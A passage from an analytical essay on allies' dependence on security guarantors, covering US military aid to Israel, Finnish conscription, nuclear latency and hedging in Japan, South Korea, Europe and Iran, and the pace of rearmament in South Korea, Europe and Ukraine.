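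That percentage understates Israel's dependence in wartime. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, American military and missile-defense aid rose from $3.8 billion in one fiscal year to $12.5 billion in the next. According to the Israeli defense ministry, the United States had sent more than 90,000 tons of weapons and equipment on 800 transport planes and 140 ships by late May 2025.

Israel's missile defenses are only partly its own. It developed Iron Dome, its short-range system, alone, but the United States has since spent over $6 billion on it, and American factories make many of the components. The two countries developed the longer-range systems together. Even with these systems, Israel needed direct help in 2024, when American ships shot down Iranian missiles. That October, the United States also sent a battery of its own high-altitude interceptors with nearly 100 soldiers to operate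 it. According to some reports, Israel's stocks of interceptors were low by then.

In May 2024 President Biden held up a shipment of 2,000-pound and 500-pound bombs to Israel because he was concerned about their use in Rafah, in southern Gaza. The larger bombs arrived only after President Trump released them in January 2025. The United States also keeps an emergency stockpile in Israel, which Israeli forces have drawn on in several wars. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States reportedly took 300,000 artillery shells from that stockpile for Ukraine in 2022 and 2023. One Israeli official said Israel hadn't objected because "it's their ammunition".

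Israeli industry could have made the bombs that Biden withheld. An Israeli defense analyst quoted by the Congressional Research Service said that Israel had avoided producing certain munitions because it was cheaper to buy them with American aid. Israel can spend most of that aid only in the United States, but it can spend shekels anywhere, so Israeli-made bombs looked expensive to the defense ministry even if they cost no more to make. The current aid agreement strengthened the incentive to buy American by phasing out Israel's right to spend part of the aid, once about a quarter, at home.

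Within months of the hold on the bombs, the government decided to produce heavy bombs and tank ammunition domestically. In January 2025 it signed contracts with the Israeli company Elbit Systems for the bombs and for a plant to make raw materials that Israel had been importing. The open disagreement with its supplier led Israel to restore production it had lost despite remembering the French embargo for 50 years.

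### What comes after 2028

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in 2026 that he wanted to end Israel's reliance on American grants within a decade. President Trump went further on November 3, announcing that the aid would stop by the end of the year (Washington Institute, *Graduating Israel from U.S. Military Aid*). He added that the United States would help again if Israel needed it (Harisi 2026, *Trump claims he will end military aid to Israel*).

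Negotiators were working on a slower end to the grants. A week later, an Israeli newspaper described a draft that would provide $16.5 billion over five years from 2028 and end the grants in 2033, according to i24NEWS's *US military aid to Israel set to be halved in 2028* (2026). The total is half the previous one because the period is half as long, so the average is still $3.3 billion a year. The American contribution to joint missile defense, now $500 million a year, would increase. As of November 9, the two governments had not announced a final agreement.

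Ending the grants might not make Israel much more independent. The Congressional Research Service's *Possible Changes in U.S. Military Aid to Israel* (2026) notes that nearly all of Israel's combat aircraft are American, so Israel may rely on American supply chains, and on American forces to help defend it, for quite some time. Israel is allowed to add its own electronics to its F-35s but not to change their software code. The Quincy Institute's *The Disappearing Aid Check*, by the former American official Steven Simon, argues that the plan would move American support from the foreign aid budget to the Pentagon's, where it would be harder to see and could even grow. Still, if Israel had to buy bombs with its own money, Israeli factories would compete for the orders on more equal terms.

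### What kept these capacities alive, and what it cost

Universal service contributed the most to Finland's ability to defend itself, but much of its cost never appears in a budget. Suppose Finland trains 25,000 conscripts a year, who serve for eight months on average and could otherwise have produced €40,000 a year each. The country then gives up about €670 million of output annually, or a quarter of 1 percent of its GDP, in addition to the 2.6 percent in the budget. In return, if each conscript remains in the reserve for 30 years, Finland maintains a reserve of 750,000 trained people. Suspending conscription for ten years would leave that reserve without its 250,000 youngest members.

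Regular exercises keep those reservists useful. They take employees away from work for some days and use the army's fuel and ammunition, but the expense is modest compared with buying aircraft. Because missing an exercise has no visible consequence in peacetime, governments short of money are tempted to make exercises one of their first cuts, as Finland did.

Domestic production is more expensive because a small country needs few tanks or bombs, so each one carries a large share of the cost of the factory. Israel's three largest arms companies deal with this by exporting nearly 70 percent of what they make. Exports keep their engineers employed between wars but make the companies dependent on foreign customers, and several governments restricted arms trade with Israel during the war in Gaza. Even one imported part in a domestic weapon, such as the Kfir's engine, can leave the foreign supplier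 with much of the control it had when it supplied the whole weapon.

No government would choose the conditions that produced the other two influences, a visible threat and the memory of abandonment. The threat made Finns willing to serve, but it meant living with a long border and a real possibility of invasion. Finland's memory of abandonment came from losing a war, and Israel's from losing a fleet of fighters. The effects of threat and memory are also hard to separate, because both countries still faced dangerous neighbors while they remembered being abandoned. The Swiss remember being surrounded, but their forces declined despite that memory once their neighbors stopped being dangerous.

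### Would any of this work under a trusted guarantor?

None of the three countries was both in serious danger and confident that someone else would deal with it. Memory and fear would probably do little to make a state in that position keep its own defenses. If it fully trusts its guarantor, an old betrayal by someone else seems irrelevant, and a visible threat seems like the guarantor's problem.

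Universal service and shelters have a better chance of lasting, because law and habit can sustain them without anyone expecting a war. The best evidence is Switzerland, where conscription and shelters survived three decades in which governments saw little reason to buy artillery. But Switzerland has a long militia tradition, and although it benefited from NATO's protection, it never had a promise of defense that it could cite as a reason to stop. Germany and several other allies that did have such a promise suspended conscription.

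A state with a trusted guarantor could also continue its exercises, but to preserve an independent ability it would have to practice regularly without the guarantor's satellites, aircraft and headquarters. Allies normally train together, so their officers learn to fight with this support. Practicing without it is cheap but awkward, since it exposes weaknesses and may suggest to both the guarantor and its enemies that the state expects to fight alone.

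Domestic production is the hardest to sustain. Israel had a strong arms industry, frequent wars and good reason to distrust foreign suppliers, and it still stopped making some bombs when the United States offered to pay for them. A state that fought fewer wars and trusted its suppliers more would have to choose the more expensive domestic product year after year. It might manage this for a few items that run out first, such as shells and interceptors, if it treated the extra cost as insurance.

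The measures most likely to last would therefore leave the state with trained people but without some of the weapons and enabling functions they need, which is roughly Switzerland's position today. Such a state could rebuild faster, because it would already have soldiers and instructors and could concentrate on equipping them, but this would be of limited use if the guarantor failed with little warning.

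## Nuclear latency: keeping the option of a weapon under a guarantor

A few nuclear weapons might make up for a lot of missing tanks and aircraft, and a state may not have to build them. It can stay under its guarantor's protection and keep the ability to make a weapon in case the protection ends. This costs less than a full army and need not break any treaty, but it helps only if the state has time to build the weapon.

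### Latency, hedging and their neighbors

Nuclear latency is the technical ability to build a nuclear weapon within a known time, without having built one. The hardest part of a weapon to obtain is the fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Whitlark and Mehta's *Hedging Our Bets* (2019) therefore calls a state latent if it can enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used reactor fuel but has not used this ability to acquire weapons.

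Hedging is a policy of keeping an independent nuclear option open while still relying on a guarantor, whereas latency is only a technical condition. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* uses "hedging" more broadly, for any strategy between pursuing nuclear weapons and giving them up. A country can own an enrichment plant for commercial reasons alone, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is hedging.

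| | Can make fissile material | Has decided to build a weapon | Has a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian industry only (South Korea) | No | No | No |
| Latency (Japan) | Yes | No | No |
| Secret weapons program (Iraq in the 1980s) | Not at first | Yes | No |
| Undeclared arsenal (Israel) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

By Whitlark and Mehta's count, 32 states have been latent at some time. Ten went on to build weapons, another 17 had a weapons program, and only five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had one. Alliances, rivalries and economic capacity predicted which states became latent, while energy needs generally did not. According to a 1987 newspaper report, even Spanish officials thought their nuclear plants deterred attack from North Africa.

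Many of these states were far from a bomb. Lodgaard, summarizing a slightly larger count of 33 states, notes that 13 got no further than laboratory quantities of fissile material, and that ten could make enough for at least one weapon but stopped there.

### Why estimates of the time vary

A state that wants a usable weapon has to obtain fissile material, turn it into a working device, and fit the device to an aircraft or missile. It may also want to test the device. The United States used an untested design on Hiroshima, but a government that skips the test will be less sure of its weapon, and its enemies may doubt that it works.

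The first step, making fissile material, takes the longest. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann reports that countries took about six years on average to show that they could enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and ten years to produce significant quantities. Of the 18 countries that tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, only seven succeeded, and they took an average of 15 years to build a large plant. But the United States had made little progress on fissile material when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and it had a bomb less than four years later. Fuhrmann thinks that a highly industrialized country could now do it in perhaps less than a year if it made this its top priority.

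Estimates also vary because analysts are timing different things. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 1999 that Japan, which already has the material, could build a crude device within a year. Some other analysts suggest less than six months, and others about two years. A warhead that fits on a missile would take longer than a crude device, and a force that could survive a first strike would take longer still.

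### The conditions for insurance

Latency is a way to shorten the rebuild time, R, for one very powerful weapon. If W is the warning time and d is the government's delay in deciding, the state is covered only if

R + d < W

If a country has 18 months' warning, but its parliament takes nine months to approve the project and building a usable weapon takes another 12, the country will be exposed for three months.

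The inequality isn't enough by itself, because an enemy able and willing to strike first could destroy the program before it is finished. Starting the work can also shorten W, since an enemy that detects it has a reason to attack sooner. Conventional rearmament carries a similar risk, but unlike a bomb program, it adds some fighting capacity before it is complete.

Iraq failed to meet these conditions in 1990. Immediately after invading Kuwait that August, Saddam Hussein ordered a crash program to produce a first weapon by April 1991. An American-led coalition began bombing in January and had freed Kuwait by the end of February. American commanders worried that Iraq might already have a bomb but attacked anyway.

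A guarantor can help its ally meet the second condition, because anyone who bombs the ally's nuclear plants risks war with the guarantor. But that protection ends if the guarantor leaves, which is also when the ally would start building a weapon.

### Bargaining with latency

Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, classifies states by how they seek nuclear weapons. His article *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* describes four strategies: hedging, sprinting for a weapon, hiding the program, and sheltered pursuit, in which a superpower ally tolerates the program. Israel finished its weapons in the 1960s partly under American shelter. Narang's later book has six strategies, three of them forms of hedging, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seeking the Bomb*. Technical hedgers such as Argentina and Brazil have some of what a weapon requires. Hard hedgers such as Sweden and Switzerland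 were not as close to the United States, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*. Insurance hedgers have a guarantor and prepare for its departure.

An insurance hedger can also use its option to build a weapon to keep the guarantor from leaving. In 1975, according to *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018), American intelligence analysts observed that a handful of allies, including West Germany, had tried to win concessions from Washington by raising the threat of proliferation.

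Volpe argues that such an ally needs enough capability to make its threat to build a weapon credible, but not so much that the guarantor expects it to build one whatever it is offered, and so doubts its promise to stop. Fuhrmann is more optimistic about advanced states, which can reassure others by accepting inspections and avoiding work that has no civilian use. If Volpe is right, an ally that keeps shortening R will eventually lose its leverage over its guarantor, even as its insurance improves.

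### Does latency deter enemies?

Fuhrmann identifies three ways an unarmed state might deter an attack. It can threaten to build nuclear weapons in response, threaten to build one and use it later in the war, or leave the enemy unsure whether it already has one. He thinks these threats can work if the state has an enrichment or reprocessing plant and the stakes are high enough to make the threat believable. For the first threat to work, others must also believe that the state won't build weapons if they leave it alone.

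In a talk about the research, Fuhrmann (2024) described a test on pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010. It measured how similarly the rivals voted at the United Nations before and after one of them became latent, compared with similar pairs in which neither did. When the newly latent state showed restraint, the rivals' positions became 8 to 12 percent more similar and stayed so for at least six years. When it was racing for a bomb, they became 10 to 32 percent less similar.

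Votes at the United Nations are only indirect evidence about decisions on war, but Fuhrmann also examined military disputes and crises in *Reaping Rewards*, a chapter of the same project. Latent states that showed restraint had fewer crises, while those that did not faced arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack. But a government may show restraint because its relations with a rival are already improving, and the statistical matching can't fully rule out that explanation.

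Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark had concluded in an earlier study that "latency by itself provides few security benefits". The two findings are compatible if the benefits to restrained states and the costs to the others roughly cancel out when averaged. Either way, the practical conclusion for a protected state is much the same, that owning the plant isn't enough.

### Japan

Japan has taken this option further than any other American ally in Asia, with American permission. It began separating plutonium at Tokai, northeast of Tokyo, in 1977, after the Carter administration dropped its objections in return for some limits. A year earlier, South Korea had given up its French plant under American pressure. In an agreement that took effect in 1988, the United States gave Japan advance consent to reprocess fuel for 30 years. Since 2018, either government has been able to end it with six months'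 notice.

Japan had about 44 metric tons of separated plutonium at the end of 2024. About 8.6 tons were in Japan, and the rest was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese fuel. The 8.6 tons are enough for more than 1,000 weapons by the International Atomic Energy Agency's rule of thumb. Japan accumulated this much unintentionally. It had planned to use the plutonium as reactor fuel, but the advanced type of reactor designed for it failed, and most ordinary reactors shut down after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Japan's large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho has been under construction since 1993.

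Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to hedging. Whitlark and Mehta describe Japan's aims as purely civilian, while Fuhrmann counts Japan as a hedger and quotes a former defense minister who called its capability a "tacit nuclear deterrent". Both could be right, since a government may build a plant for energy and later value it for other reasons. In December 2025, Japanese media quoted an unnamed security official in the prime minister's office as saying that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The government replied that its policy of not possessing them had not changed.

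Japan's material is under inspection, so an attempt to divert it would probably become public quickly. Japan also has no warhead, and it is only now acquiring long-range missiles. Its R is probably between several months and two years, which might be short enough if the United States left gradually, but would be far too long if an American president declined to fight in a crisis over Taiwan.

### South Korea

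South Korea has the opposite combination, with powerful ballistic missiles but no plant for making fissile material. Its agreement with the United States doesn't let it enrich or reprocess American-supplied material without American consent. Because it has no such plant, it is not a latent state by Whitlark and Mehta's definition, despite having more than 20 power reactors.

Polls usually find that about 70 percent or more of South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Support is much lower among officials and foreign policy specialists, who pay more attention to the likely sanctions and the possible loss of the alliance. Still, public opinion gives the government something to bargain with in dealing with the United States. In January 2023, President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might build its own weapons if the North Korean threat grew. That April, the United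 States agreed to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning and to send a nuclear-armed submarine to visit, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build nuclear weapons.

Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung, has asked for technology instead. After a summit in October 2025, the United States backed South Korean plans for nuclear-powered submarines and said it would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing. Formal talks on carrying out the agreements began in June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*).

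On November 6, 2026, South Korea's arms procurement agency approved a plan to start the submarine project in 2027 and put the first boat into service in the late 2030s. But the two governments had not agreed on the reactor fuel, according to *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026). South Korea wants a separate military agreement like the one that lets the United States and Britain help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Shin Beom-chul, a former South Korean vice defense minister, expects more constraints now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress, because many in the party care strongly about nonproliferation.

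A submarine reactor isn't a weapon, and if the United States supplies its fuel, South Korea will depend on the United States in another way. An enrichment plant would shorten R much more. Building one from nothing could take a decade or longer at the average pace, though South Korea's nuclear industry is much stronger than those of most countries that have tried. The United States has promised to support enrichment, the part that matters most for latency, but has not yet allowed it.

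Talk of nuclear weapons could put even this at risk. Eliot Kang, a former US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, warned in June that such rhetoric could complicate the submarine talks (Lee (2026), in *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). The public pressure that helped Yoon get closer consultation in 2023 may make Congress less willing to approve enrichment now.

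### Germany, Poland and the French offer

Doubts about the United States have revived the nuclear debate in Europe too. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as the countries best placed to benefit from latency, since they can make fissile material and few people suspect them of secretly building weapons.

Germany would face legal and practical obstacles to building a nuclear weapon. Its enrichment plant at Gronau belongs to Urenco, a company in which the British and Dutch governments each own a third. Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023. It also renounced nuclear weapons in the 1990 treaty on reunification. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has sought talks with France and Britain about nuclear protection but has not proposed a German bomb.

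Poland has fewer options because it has no enrichment or reprocessing plant and is still preparing to build its first nuclear power station. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament in March 2025 that the country should seek the most modern capabilities, including ones related to nuclear weapons, and President Andrzej Duda asked the United States to station nuclear weapons there. But at the average pace, Poland would need about ten years to produce enough material for a weapon, so it can't use latency as insurance against an American withdrawal this decade.

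France made a different offer in March 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron announced that it would increase its number of warheads. He invited European partners, including Germany and Poland, to join French nuclear exercises and possibly host French nuclear-capable aircraft for limited periods. Only the French president would decide whether to use the weapons. Fix and Fiott point out that a European deterrent could be credible with fewer warheads than Russia has, but they think the allies aren't ready to take collective responsibility for such a deterrent.

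The French offer could therefore add a second guarantor, but it would not give Germany or Poland a weapons option of their own. A second guarantor is useful because they would lose protection only if both guarantors failed at once. But Poles would have to ask whether a French president would risk Paris for Warsaw. France elects a new president in April 2027, and Macron can't bind his successor.

### The strikes on Iran

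Iran's former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani predicted that once Iran had mastered the production of nuclear fuel, its neighbors would see that "to attack Iran would be foolhardy". By 2025 Iran had mastered it and had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, far above the level power stations use and close to weapons grade. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its scientists, and American bombers then hit three sites, including the enrichment plant at Fordow, deep under a mountain. American and Israeli attacks in 2026 caused Iran further substantial setbacks, according to *Israeli Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy.

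The strikes on Iran count against Fuhrmann's argument that scattered, buried and advanced facilities make preventive strikes less attractive, for which he had used Iran as an example. They fit his condition about restraint better, because Iran had hidden earlier weapons work and the site at Fordow. But American intelligence agencies said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. If they were right, a state that is not building a bomb can still be attacked because its enemies don't believe it will keep holding back.

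Bombing can't remove what Iran's surviving scientists know, and inspectors couldn't establish where the enriched uranium was for months after the first strikes. Nicole Grajewski and Jane Darby Menton, as summarized in the *TNSR Vol 8 Issue 4 Book Roundtable* (2025), think the attacks made Iran feel much more vulnerable and weakened the political barriers to building a weapon. So the attacks may have lengthened Iran's R while giving it a stronger reason to start building one.

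Japan's position is very different from Iran's. Its program is open, and its guarantor is the United States, one of the countries that attacked Iran. Iran had no ally willing to fight for it. If the United States withdrew its protection, Japan would lose part of that advantage. If Japan then started to build a bomb, China might see it much as Israel saw Iran.

### Does hedging drive the guarantor away?

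Most of the evidence from American alliances suggests that openly keeping the option of a weapon doesn't make the guarantor leave. Fuhrmann found that latent American allies that showed restraint eventually hosted more US troops, though latency may not be the cause, since dangerous neighbors could lead an ally both to seek latency and to receive more troops. Whitlark, Mehta and Eleonora Mattiacci found that the United States was more likely to cooperate with latent states whose programs were in the open. They suggest that the United States may be trying to win these states over before they build weapons.

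The programs that the United States shut down in South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, were secret attempts to get close to a weapon. The United States threatened its alliance with South Korea over a single plant, but it let Japan operate one. It did so partly because Japan's plant was public and Japan accepted American conditions, and partly because it trusted Japan more. An ally therefore can't be sure in advance that its guarantor will tolerate a hedge.

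The safest hedge is one that the guarantor has approved, but approval gives the guarantor some control over it. Japan's consent agreement can end with six months' notice, and South Korea may need American fuel for its submarines. A guarantor that left on good terms would have little reason to interfere and might help its former ally build a weapon, but one that left after a quarrel, or in a deal with the ally's enemy, could demand that the plants close.

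Hedging also preserves only a narrow set of capabilities. It keeps nuclear engineers in practice and can save a state years of work on fissile material, but it doesn't provide the satellites, air defenses and ammunition that the state would need while it built the weapon. A finished bomb wouldn't replace them either. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, presumably because it didn't believe Britain would use nuclear weapons over them. Britain needed ships, aircraft and infantry to take them back.

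## How fast states rearm when they doubt their guarantor

When West Germany joined NATO in 1955, it had been without an army for ten years. It planned to raise 12 divisions within about four years, but the twelfth came under NATO command only in 1965. The buildup took this long even though the country had a booming economy, conscription and American weapons, and most of its new officers had fought in the Second World War.

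So West Germany took about as long to rebuild an army as it had spent without one. But allied troops guarded the country throughout and nobody attacked it, so this alone doesn't show that rebuilding takes longer than the warning a state gets when its guarantor is failing. To test that premise, we need to know how long each part of a defense takes to restore and how much notice worried allies have had.

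### Money, people and factories

| What the state must restore | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Germany's borrowing reform, 2025 | 3 weeks |
| Recruits | Poland's growth from 100,000 to over 200,000 troops | About 9 years |
| Officers | West Germany's army, 1955–65 | 10 years, starting with veterans |
| Factories | A German shell plant | 18 months to open, over 3 years to full output |
| Enabling functions | Europe's replacement of American support | Up to 10 years, by experts' estimates |

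On February 28, 2025, President Trump berated Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, in the Oval Office. By March 21, both houses of the German parliament had voted to exempt defense spending above 1 percent of GDP from the constitution's limit on borrowing. Germany could do this because it had much less debt than other large European countries. France, Italy and Britain are finding it harder to pay for higher budgets, according to ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026). (ICDS is an Estonian think tank.)

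Germany has had much more trouble finding soldiers. Its armed forces had about 181,000 members at the end of 2024, roughly as many as six years earlier, although the government's target was 203,000. The goal is now 260,000 by 2035, which would require a net gain of more than 7,000 people a year. Since January 2026, young men have had to answer a questionnaire about military service, but serving is still voluntary. Poland doubled its forces between 2015 and 2024 without bringing back conscription, though tens of thousands of its new troops serve part-time.

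The ten years West Germany took are probably close to the minimum for building a large officer corps. Its new commanders had to learn about nuclear weapons and NATO procedures, but they already knew how to lead troops in battle. A state that had neglected its army for 40 years would have few such people to recall.

Shell production can expand faster than missile production. The German company Rheinmetall started building a shell plant in Lower Saxony in February 2024, opened it in August 2025, and expects to reach 350,000 shells a year in 2027. The European Commission put the EU's total capacity at 1 million shells a year in January 2024 and aimed to double it by the end of 2025. The defense analyst Mark Cancian told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that factories should produce about 600 Patriot missiles in 2026 and aim to make 2,000 a year by 2030. Another analyst told the newspaper that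 Germany had bought Patriot systems but had no missiles to fire from them. The German defense ministry wouldn't discuss its stocks.

### South Korea after 1971

In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would expect its Asian allies to do more for their own defense. Under this policy, known as the Nixon Doctrine, the United States would give local forces aid and training to help them handle small conflicts and insurgencies on their own (OSD Historical Office, *Limited Retrenchment in East Asia*). The United States withdrew a division from South Korea in 1971 and, according to Kwon's *Mars and Manna* (2018), planned to withdraw its remaining forces by 1976.

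In 1971 South Korea needed an arms industry more than a larger army. At the end of that year it had 623,316 troops and more than 2.3 million local reservists, while North Korea had 467,700 troops, according to K-Developedia's *Defense Policy*. Many of the South's officers had fought in Korea or Vietnam. But until the 1960s its army got all its supplies through American aid, and in 1971 the country still depended on that aid even for guns and ammunition.

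South Korean President Park Chung Hee set up a state weapons laboratory in 1970. The first weapon parts came from scrap dealers in Seoul, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The First Military Weapon Parts Came from the 'Cheonggyecheon Scrap Dealer'*. A ten-year plan called for the country to make small arms and ammunition by 1976, and tanks, aircraft, guided missiles and warships by the early 1980s.

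Park's government took longer to find the money. Nixon had promised $1.5 billion in military aid in exchange for the withdrawal, but Congress soon cut it because of the cost of the Vietnam War. In 1974 the government began the Yulgok project, a secret long-term program to buy and develop weapons. In July 1975, four years after the American division had left, it introduced a special tax to pay for the project.

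Much of South Korea's arms industry grew inside civilian companies. A 1973 law offered large family-owned firms such as Hyundai and Daewoo cheap loans and tax breaks if they made weapons, and exempted their skilled workers from military service. Firms that failed to meet the government's standards risked losing these privileges. The government also built steelworks, shipyards and machinery plants that could supply both the army and export markets. Kwon credits this policy with much of the country's later industrial success.

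A democracy might have struggled to rearm the way South Korea did under Park Chung-hee. Park declared martial law in October 1972, dissolved the National Assembly and gave himself the presidency for life. A 1973 law treated strikes in weapons factories as threats to national security.

By the late 1970s South Korea could make all its basic weapons, according to K-Developedia's *Forging a Shield*. That was about eight years after the American division left. Heavier weapons took longer. Hyundai received a contract to produce tanks in 1974, but the army didn't get its first modern South Korean tank, the K1, until the second half of the 1980s, and an American company had designed it.

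The same history puts South Korea's military strength at 54.2 percent of North Korea's in 1981 and 71 percent in 1992, when the Yulgok project ended, having cost more than 28 trillion won. At that rate, the South would have caught up in about 2011. The percentages are uncertain because they combine very different weapons into a single number, and because a government that wants money for its army has a reason to exaggerate the enemy's strength. South Korea didn't need to match the North to have a good chance of stopping an invasion.

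South Korea never had to find out whether its own forces were enough. The other American division stayed, and the United States supplied much of the technology for the new weapons, even while blocking the reprocessing plant and limiting South Korea's missiles. The Yulgok project shows how long a determined government took to build an arms industry while its guarantor still protected it. If all the American troops had left by 1976, South Korea would have had to rely on an industry that was still learning to make rifles and ammunition.

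### Why Europeans began to doubt the United States

The start of Europe's warning time is harder to date. Trump had questioned the value of NATO since his first campaign. European governments had mostly waited for him to leave office, but the events of 2025 and 2026 were harder to wait out.

In March 2025 the United States openly suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine for about a week. That October, the US Army announced that it wouldn't replace an infantry brigade leaving Romania. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries in his campaign to acquire Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory. He soon withdrew the threat, but Greenland was still causing friction at NATO's summit in Ankara in July, according to Janes' *Ankara summit underscores NATO unity as defence spending risks persist* (2026). At the summit Trump also complained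 that the allies had not helped enough with American and Israeli action against Iran.

Meanwhile the United States was reducing both its troops in Europe and the forces it would assign to NATO in a crisis, as Fix and Fiott describe. In June 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced a six-month review of the remaining forces and bases.

Allies can see a troop withdrawal as it happens, because moving a brigade and its equipment takes months. The threats over Greenland involved no troop movements, but they made Europeans wonder whether a president who wanted an ally's territory would fight to defend it. An ally can respond to the loss of a brigade by raising one of its own, but it has no equally obvious response to doubts about the guarantor's intentions, and it may not learn that they were justified until the day it is attacked.

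### European spending since 2022

At the 2025 Hague summit, NATO allies promised to spend 5 percent of GDP by 2035, with at least 3.5 percent for core defense and up to 1.5 percent for related needs such as protecting infrastructure. They will review the plan in 2029. Spain obtained an exemption.

Defense spending by the European allies and Canada grew by 33 percent in real terms between 2014 and 2022, and by 54 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). Average annual growth rose from less than 4 percent to more than 15 percent. ICDS expects these allies to spend about $634 billion in 2026, or 2.53 percent of their combined GDP, compared with about $850 billion for the United States. The allies' total would be roughly 11 percent above NATO's figure for 2025, so growth would be slower than in the previous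 three years.

Defense spending varies widely around the average. Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland will spend more than 4.6 percent of GDP on defense in 2026, while ten allies will spend only slightly more than 2 percent. CSIS reported that every ally with armed forces had reached 2 percent in 2025, but the revised figures ICDS uses put Czechia, Slovenia and Albania below that level.

Doubt about the United States can't explain most of this pattern. The surge began in 2022, when President Biden was sending weapons to Ukraine and more troops to Europe. All the allies depend on the same guarantor, but those closest to Russia have raised spending the most. Spending grew nearly 20 percent in 2025, the year Trump returned to office, but many governments had drawn up that year's budgets before his return. The main cause is probably fear of Russia, with American pressure and doubt about the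 guarantee contributing. Europe's rearmament is therefore good evidence of how fast rich states can rearm when they feel threatened, but weaker evidence that losing trust in a guarantor is enough to make them start.

### Replacing the American-supplied functions

*The good, the bad and the ugly* (Ruitenberg, February 2026) reports the views of 16 experts from European research institutions on how soon Europe could do without American support.

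| Function | When Europe could have enough |
|---|---|
| Airlift and aerial refuelling | Already, or within a few years |
| Satellite communications, battlefield command, reconnaissance drones, long-range strike | Within five years, according to most of the experts |
| Air and missile defense | Five to ten years |

The result for airlift is more encouraging than the assessment of NATO's former spokesperson, who stressed how much of it the United States provides. They may differ because they concern different wars. Europe needs large transport aircraft to send an army to Africa, but it can move one to Poland mostly by road and rail.

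At the Ankara summit, NATO announced joint purchases of refuelling aircraft, high-altitude surveillance drones and airborne early-warning aircraft. All three are existing models, which European governments can buy sooner than they could develop their own. Projects to develop new designs have gone worse. ICDS cites the cancellation of the Future Combat Air System, a fighter that France, Germany and Spain were developing together, and of Germany's F-126 frigate.

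The five-year estimates assume that governments keep spending and that programs run roughly on time. The experts were judging when Europe would have the equipment, and, as Stewart argued, its officers will probably need longer to get used to running a large war without American direction.

### Ukraine's missile warnings

Ukraine is the most recent example of how suddenly one of these functions can fail. It has no defense treaty with the United States but had come to rely on American intelligence.

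On October 12, 2026, CNN cited two European officials as saying that the Trump administration had threatened to suspend intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and European purchases of American weapons for Ukraine, unless it stopped striking Russian energy sites (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine*, 2026). The first reports that Ukraine might no longer be receiving ballistic missile warnings appeared the same day.

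Ukraine got no early warnings on October 13–14 or October 19, according to *Why this U.S. intel cutoff was different* (Lastovyria, 2026). Some people in Kyiv woke to explosions before the sirens sounded. Rescue crews couldn't tell when to leave a site that Russia might hit a second time. Ukrainian forces also had less access to Starlink, the American satellite internet service they use at the front. Zelenskyy said on October 20 that the warnings had resumed, according to *US restores ballistic missile warnings to Ukraine* (Murdoch, 2026).

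Fix and Fiott describe this as an American suspension of intelligence cooperation, but the American government denies suspending it. Raufoglu reports in *Uncertainty Over US Intelligence To Ukraine As Russia Pounds Kyiv* that Trump said the United States was still sharing intelligence, and American officials blamed the missed warnings on weather and technical problems. A Ukrainian aviation expert told Lastovyria that so many reliable systems were very unlikely to fail at once. Ukraine had nothing to replace the warnings with, whatever the cause.

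During an earlier cutoff, a retired Ukrainian officer told the Kyiv Independent that crews usually keep long-range radars off so that Russia can't find them, and turn them on when satellites detect a launch. Without satellite warnings, crews must either leave the radars on and risk losing them, or keep them off and detect missiles late.

How quickly Ukraine's partners could replace American help depends on the kind of help.

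By November 2025 European governments had filled some of the gaps in weapons supplies left by American cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cutoff of US Intelligence Could Harm Ukraine More Than Arms Halt* (2025). Ukraine also makes most of its own drones. But European factories produce only 40 to 60 Taurus cruise missiles and 50 to 100 Storm Shadow or Scalp missiles a year, while Russia makes 500 of one type of cruise missile alone, according to estimates in an EUISS brief (2025). Many of the other weapons Europeans send are American, so the United States can still block their delivery. In the fall of 2026, it took nearly a month to approve a delivery of Patriot missiles.

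President Emmanuel Macron claimed in January 2026 that France now supplied two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. A western official said that Ukraine could rely far less on the United States "within months", according to Euromaidan Press' *FT* (2026). Kyrylo Budanov, then Ukraine's military intelligence chief, had been less hopeful a month earlier. In RBC-Ukraine's *Intel chief outlines Ukraine's critical reliance on US intelligence support*, he named satellite images and missile warnings as the two areas where Ukraine critically depended on the United States, but he thought Ukraine could cope with a partial loss of free intelligence as long as its commercial contracts continued.

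Missile warnings will take much longer to replace. In *U.S. Space-Based Ballistic Missile Early Warning and Ukraine*, Hoffmann (2026) thinks Europe can't replace them before the 2030s. According to IISS findings reported by Euromaidan Press, European countries started at least three projects that could have helped but never finished them. Several European countries formed a missile defense coalition in July 2026 and are working with Ukraine on a system called Freyja, which EUISS describes as a medium-term project.

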